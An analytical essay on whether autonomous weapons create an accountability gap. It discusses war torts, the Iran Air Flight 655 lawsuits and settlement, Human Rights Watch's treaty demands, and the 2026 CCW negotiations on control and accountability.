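Crootof thinks states might accept war torts because these would separate payment from guilt. Her example is the Treaty of Versailles. Its clause making Germany responsible for the losses of the First World War became known as the "War Guilt Clause", and Germans felt it as a national humiliation. She argues that a clearer distinction between liability and guilt would have made it less humiliating. This is plausible, but it makes war torts difficult to use as a substitute for punishment. Governments may agree to pay because payment carries little condemnation, and condemnation is what Human Rights Watch wants for victims. Payment by a state also doesn't single out an offender, so any blame people attach to it falls on the whole country.

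Crootof says one act can be both a war crime and a war tort, so state and individual liability need not compete. Her example is Henry Wirz, the Confederate officer hanged after the American Civil War for his treatment of prisoners. She argues that if he had done his best with too little food and shelter, the Confederacy should have paid and he should not have been branded a war criminal. If he had also enjoyed tormenting prisoners, both he and the Confederacy should have been held responsible. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dickinson (2018) points to administrative accountability as a further route, which she considers overlooked. An army's internal inquiry, for example, could end an officer's career without a criminal conviction.

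### Iran Air Flight 655

A case from 1988 tested several of these substitutes. On 3 July, during the Iran–Iraq War, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iranian airliner took off from a nearby airport. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board, including, according to Crootof, 66 children. The ship's computerised air defence system, Aegis, had a mode in which it could engage threats by itself, but that day it was in a semi-autonomous mode and the crew authorised the attack.

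The families' American lawsuits failed. Relatives of four passengers sued the government and 12 defence contractors in *Nejad v. United States* (1989). The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California held that the Constitution left such military decisions, and the way the Navy carried them out, to the president and his subordinates. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), other relatives argued that the crew had been negligent and that the Aegis air defence system was badly designed. The Ninth Circuit was more willing to review a military operation, and said that courts could decide claims for damages arising from one. It nevertheless upheld the dismissal because the combatant activities exception protected the government, and it found that the manufacturer of Aegis was immune as well.

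The Ninth Circuit judges explained the exception by the aims of tort law, which overlap with the aims Human Rights Watch assigns to punishment. Fear of liability makes people careful, but they reasoned that Congress did not want sailors to be cautious in battle. Tort law also gives innocent victims a remedy, but war produces countless innocent victims, and the judges saw little sense in compensating only those harmed by negligence. They also thought few Americans would want to punish servicemen for what they did to save their own lives.

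Iran instead sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in May 1989, as the U.S. Department of Justice noted in a legal opinion. The United States objected to the court's jurisdiction, and the two governments settled in February 1996, before any hearing on the objections, according to the court's case summary, *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*.

The figure most often cited for the settlement, $131.8 million, is misleading because less than half of it was for the victims' heirs. Under the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims were to receive $61.8 million, an average of about $249,000 per victim. Briscoe, in *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet*, reported for the Associated Press that the rate was $300,000 for a victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for one who had not. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's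 *Partial Award on Agreed Terms* (1996) shows that the other $70 million went into separate accounts. The two sides disagreed about what the money was for. American officials said this part settled banking claims, while Briscoe noted that Iran's state news agency described $30 million as compensation for the aircraft. Three members of the Tribunal added a remark that the greater part of the total was evidently for the case at the International Court of Justice.

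Crootof notes that the United States offered to compensate the victims' families shortly after the disaster, but the settlement that provided money for the Iranian families came more than seven years later and did not cover the other 42 victims. People from Italy, Yugoslavia, the United Arab Emirates, India and Pakistan had also been on board, and according to the U.S. Department of Justice, their governments had asked for compensation.

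The families got very little of what a conviction is supposed to provide. The International Court of Justice text mentions that the United States had expressed "deep regret", but it contains no admission of fault, and the parties agreed that it would not be a legal precedent. In the earlier lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California had recorded the American position that the attack was lawful self-defence and that Iran was ultimately responsible. According to Crootof, no one in the Navy, including the ship's crew, was ever publicly punished. She also argues that if war torts did not exist, public outcry after an autonomous weapon disaster would lead courts to stretch the criminal law. The aftermath of Flight 655 gives some reason to doubt this, because Iran called the attack a massacre and no such expansion followed.

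### The comparison with human-operated weapons

People identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a target and decided to fire, yet no family won damages in court and no state admitted fault. The Ninth Circuit held that immunity would apply whether the Navy's missiles were "smart" or dumb, and even if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately. The civil immunities that *Mind the Gap* describes therefore do not arise from a weapon's autonomy, and a ban on autonomous weapons would leave them in place.

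This supports Heller's complaint that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well and never acts out of fear or anger. These critics may also idealise the legal system, since courts often convict no one when soldiers kill civilians unlawfully. In 2025 Human Rights Watch acknowledged that people also violate rights, "sometimes egregiously", but replied that people, unlike machines, can face and understand the consequences. This reply concerns what can happen, whereas the objection is about what usually happens. If a trial would almost never have taken place anyway, victims lose less when an autonomous weapon makes one impossible than Human Rights Watch's argument suggests.

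However, one incident cannot establish how often such trials take place. The absence of convictions over Flight 655 doesn't prove impunity either, since a crew that honestly mistook an airliner for a fighter may have committed no crime. But because the crew was human, a prosecutor could have tried to find out by asking the captain of the *Vincennes* what he believed about the aircraft and why, whereas no one held such a belief about the minibus.

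## From the accountability gap to a treaty

To argue from the accountability gap to a ban, Human Rights Watch has to show that lesser measures, such as restrictions on how armies use the weapon, would fail. Even if no court could convict anyone for the minibus strike, that alone would not show that states should ban the weapon.

### Why Human Rights Watch rejected regulation in 2015

In *Mind the Gap*, Docherty based this step on a prediction that if a treaty allowed armies to use fully autonomous weapons in some circumstances, their use would spread beyond those circumstances. Her precedent was cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Their defenders said that armies could use them lawfully away from civilians, but armies also used them in populated places, and in 2008 more than 100 states agreed to ban them outright.

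The prediction is plausible, but it would apply to any dangerous weapon, whether or not a court could hold someone accountable for its use. Accountability matters because a rule that keeps the weapon away from towns will deter commanders only if a court can punish those who break it. But breaches of such a rule are the easiest kind of case to prosecute. If states made it a crime to launch the weapon in a busy district, a court would have to decide whether the commander launched it there, but not what he believed about the minibus.

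The Convention on Cluster Munitions attaches criminal penalties to a total ban in this way, and states could also attach them to a restriction. The accountability gap is therefore a reason for a clear rule about deployment, but it does not settle whether the rule should apply everywhere or only near civilians. The case for applying it everywhere is the same as Docherty's point about cluster munitions, that an army without the weapon cannot misuse it in an emergency.

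### The present demand

The coalition adopted a more complicated proposal in November 2019, and Human Rights Watch elaborated it in October 2020. It has three parts:

- **A general duty** to keep meaningful human control over the use of force.
- **Bans** on autonomous weapons systems that lack such control, and on those that target people.
- **Rules** for all other autonomous weapons systems, so that people keep control of them in practice.

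This proposal goes further than the 2015 report, even though it openly permits some autonomous weapons. The report had not proposed banning those, since it concerned only weapons without meaningful human control. The proposal's ban on systems that lack such control covers roughly the same weapons as before, and it adds a ban on targeting people and rules for the remaining systems.

The permitted uses fit poorly with the 2015 prediction, however. If such uses spread, a loitering weapon that the treaty allows against tanks in open country may end up over the busy district. Human Rights Watch could reply that no navy would give up a defensive gun like Phalanx, but that argument is about feasibility, and opponents of a ban could have made it in 2015.

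Accountability supports some parts of the demand for a treaty much better than others. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) uses it to support the general duty, because meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. But when Human Rights Watch asked for the ban on targeting people in January 2026, it cited algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity, and did not mention accountability. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, wants the same ban mainly to protect people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons that target people would endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, and that police forces and armed groups might acquire them.

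By 2026 accountability was no longer prominent in the campaign's general appeals. Stop Killer Robots' August brief to governments, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), does not mention it. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published days before the November conference, describes the danger of inaction as leaving civilians "dangerously exposed".

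The loitering weapon shows how far these reasons can diverge. Someone who cared only about accountability would worry more about it than about a sentry gun that fires at people crossing a fenced border. The loitering weapon raises the accountability problem acutely, but a ban on targeting people would probably not cover it because it looks for vehicles. The ban would cover the sentry gun even if a guard watched every engagement and had time to stop it, in which case a court could judge the guard without much difficulty.

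### Closing the gap without a ban

Human Rights Watch's premise is that the gap exists because no human controls the attack. If so, restoring control should close it, and states could do this through regulation. They would require commanders to limit the area, duration and targets of each mission, and would train operators and test the weapons. A separate ban might seem redundant, because a weapon that nobody could control would already fail these requirements.

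In January 2026 Human Rights Watch objected that the draft then under discussion contained duties to maintain control but did not make clear that a lack of control warranted a prohibition. Without a prohibition, a state that breaches its duty of control can keep the weapon and promise to supervise it better, rather than having to give it up.

Russia and the United States oppose even binding regulation, arguing that existing law suffices, according to the Reuters report *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026). They explained their positions at a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in a machine-generated transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Russia saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and thought that the weapons could help armies comply with the law. It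 called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. The United States wanted experts to work out in more detail how existing rules apply, and states to share information voluntarily about their practice.

They are right that international humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, and nobody in the talks disputes it. But even if that law imposes enough duties, it may lead to few convictions. The commander in the example must already take precautions to spare civilians. If he carelessly fails to, his state has broken the law, but he may not have committed a war crime. Under Russia's approach, others would also judge him by a standard of control that his own army had chosen.

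### Box V of the rolling text

The states in the CCW's expert group negotiated over a "rolling text", a draft that the chair kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers accountability in its fifth section, Box V. Its wording was provisional because the states had agreed to treat no part of the text as final until they had settled all of it.

Under paragraph 1, states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons, "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This does not answer the gap argument, which is about whether humans can be held accountable. The paragraph also concerns people's *decisions*, and in the minibus case the commander decided to launch the weapon.

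Under paragraph 2, which is more ambitious, states "must ensure individual accountability", including by operating the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". But they have to do so only "in accordance with their obligations under IHL" (international humanitarian law). Those obligations do not require states to convict a person who lacked the mental element, so paragraph 2 does not guarantee that someone will be held accountable for every unlawful death. Box V creates no new offence and does not lower the state of mind that a prosecutor must prove.

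The remaining paragraphs are more practical. States "should" provide understandable controls, instructions and training. They "must" suppress violations and have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents, which could mean an army investigates itself. Box V does not mention compensation for victims.

These measures could still affect the minibus case. Together with Box IV, which asks states to test the weapons and make sure commanders understand their limitations, they would make it harder for a commander to plead ignorance. A commander trained in this way would probably know the weapon's error rate. The rules would therefore narrow the gap where recklessness is enough for a conviction, but leave much of it open where the law requires near-certainty.

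A different provision, in Box III, might have prevented the strike. It restricted the weapons to "military objects", which the ICRC understands as things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. An armed pickup truck is a military target only because of how someone is using it. That use can end before the weapon strikes, as in the ICRC's example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. On this reading, the provision would have barred the commander from sending the loitering weapon after pickups. By July 2026 the draft no longer contained the restriction.

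Stop Killer Robots responded to Box V on 4 March 2026. It welcomed the statement about machines and insisted that chains of command "will and must always be human". It also welcomed the measures on interfaces, instructions and training, because they help users understand a weapon and so contribute to meaningful human control. The coalition sought to address the accountability gap through control before the attack, and did not ask for a new offence or a lower mental element. Advocates of regulation also propose such control, but the coalition wanted it in a binding treaty.

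In January, Human Rights Watch had objected to the removal of wording from Box III. An earlier draft required the weapons' effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. The December version required only that those people be able to adequately anticipate and control the effects. Human Rights Watch wanted the earlier wording restored because it considered the four qualities in it essential to meaningful control. Traceability also matters for trials, because investigators have to reconstruct the strike.

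### What survived in September 2026

The July 2026 draft again included the four qualities, this time as requirements on how the weapons operate. When the final session opened, Docherty asked states to adopt that draft or a stronger one. Her statement of 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), listed the four qualities and the "measures to promote accountability" among the elements to preserve.

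The group adopted its report on Saturday 5 September (AFP, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The official date is 4 September because the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had stopped the clock. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

The report kept accountability as a principle. In den Bosch listed measures on responsibility and accountability among the agreed elements, along with prohibitions and a requirement of "control and human judgement". France also found an "articulation of accountability" in the report, but said the subjects still missing included its practical implementation, the review of modified weapons, and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. It is less clear from these accounts whether the report kept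 traceability. In den Bosch spoke of a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, which is weaker than being able to trace and explain a particular strike.

Some governments also limited the legal weight of the remaining text. According to a United Nations transcript of the session before the adoption, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard, and that "must" only reflected obligations each state already had. On that reading, a duty to ensure individual accountability would add nothing to the existing law, which Human Rights Watch found inadequate in 2015.

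The definition of the weapons at least remained broad. In den Bosch stated for the record that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It covers a weapon when the people planning the attack specify only a category of target and the system finds the members, but not when they have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. The loitering weapon over the district, which looks for anything resembling an armed pickup, would be covered.

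In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but called it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

### The review conference of November 2026

The decision on negotiations fell to the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Support for a treaty was wide, although the published counts measure different things. Automated Decision Research, the coalition's monitoring arm, counted support both for a binding instrument in general and for negotiating on the expert group's draft in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Løvold (2026) reported a vote in a UN General Assembly committee in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on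 autonomous weapons* gives a count from the conference itself.

| What states supported | Number of states |
|---|---|
| A UN resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument" (29 October 2026) | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstaining |
| A legally binding instrument, counted over several years | 130 |
| A legally binding instrument, counted midway through the review conference | 98 |
| Negotiations based on the expert group's draft (4 September 2026) | 76, of which 70 are CCW members |

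The UN resolution attracted the most support partly because it left open whether the instrument would be binding. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel still voted against it. The 76 states had endorsed drafts from before the final week of cuts, so they may not all have liked the resulting text.

None of these majorities could decide the matter, because the CCW works by consensus. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and delegates spent the week in informal talks. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States proposed five more years of discussion on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, while France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding rules.

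*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night of the conference. The conference had started from a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, this had become a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Ninety minutes later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

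The states therefore told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with a report due in 2028. They did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding, and any one state can still prevent it from becoming so.

Stop Killer Robots called this a watered-down mandate that did not genuinely open the way to a binding instrument, and Human Rights Watch called the result disappointing (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, called it "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The mandate keeps the governments with the most advanced weapons in the talks but does not commit them to any rule on accountability.

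### Moving to another forum

The coalition had prepared for a blockage. In its August brief, it told states that the choice of forum mattered less than starting negotiations, which it thought would need only one year. It pointed to Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the 128 members, at least 65, can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. Seventy members had already supported negotiations on the draft, so there might be enough votes, although endorsing negotiations in a speech is easier than forcing a conference on Russia and the United States.

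States could also move the negotiations out of the CCW. Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), issued by an American group that campaigns on the risks of AI, urged them on 21 November to "take the issue elsewhere". Three days later Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, was more cautious in an interview for Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). He thought that the states most committed to a treaty were increasingly prepared to move, but that whether they would start an equivalent of the Oslo Process, the talks outside the CCW that produced the cluster munitions ban, depended on what the experts achieved in 2027 and 2028.

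Not every supporter of a treaty would negotiate one outside the CCW. In September South Africa had called for a clear negotiating mandate but warned against taking the subject out of the CCW. A separate treaty could contain the strict prohibitions and criminal penalties that cannot win consensus there, but it would bind only the states that joined. If the army that destroyed the minibus belonged to a state that had not joined, the treaty would make its commander no easier to convict.

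### When a person approves each strike

An army can also avoid the proposed bans by using targeting software whose recommendations an officer approves or rejects. Human Rights Watch addressed this software in a June 2026 briefing and called for a moratorium.

Suppose the army in the district switches to such software. An officer receives 80 recommendations an hour, so he has 45 seconds for each. He sees a blurred vehicle and a confidence score, and he approves the strike on the minibus. Unlike in the earlier case, a person held a belief about the minibus, and a prosecutor can ask what it was. The officer will answer that he trusted the software, which had classified the vehicle as military. If judges at the International Criminal Court believed him, they would very probably acquit him because he had made an honest mistake.

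He can be prosecuted because he approved the strike, but approving it did not give him the knowledge that a conviction requires. Judges applying the *Galić* standard could ask whether a reasonable officer would have approved the strike on so little information. But the superior who set the pace, and perhaps discouraged refusals, did not approve any strike and may have known nothing about the minibus.

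Human control secures accountability only when the person who approves a target has enough time, has information that does not come from the software alone, and is free to refuse. Without these conditions, adding an approval button would easily satisfy a ban that applied only to weapons acting without approval. A moratorium on the software would at least give governments time to check whether these conditions are met. They could start with the logs, which may show how many seconds officers spend on each target and how often they refuse.
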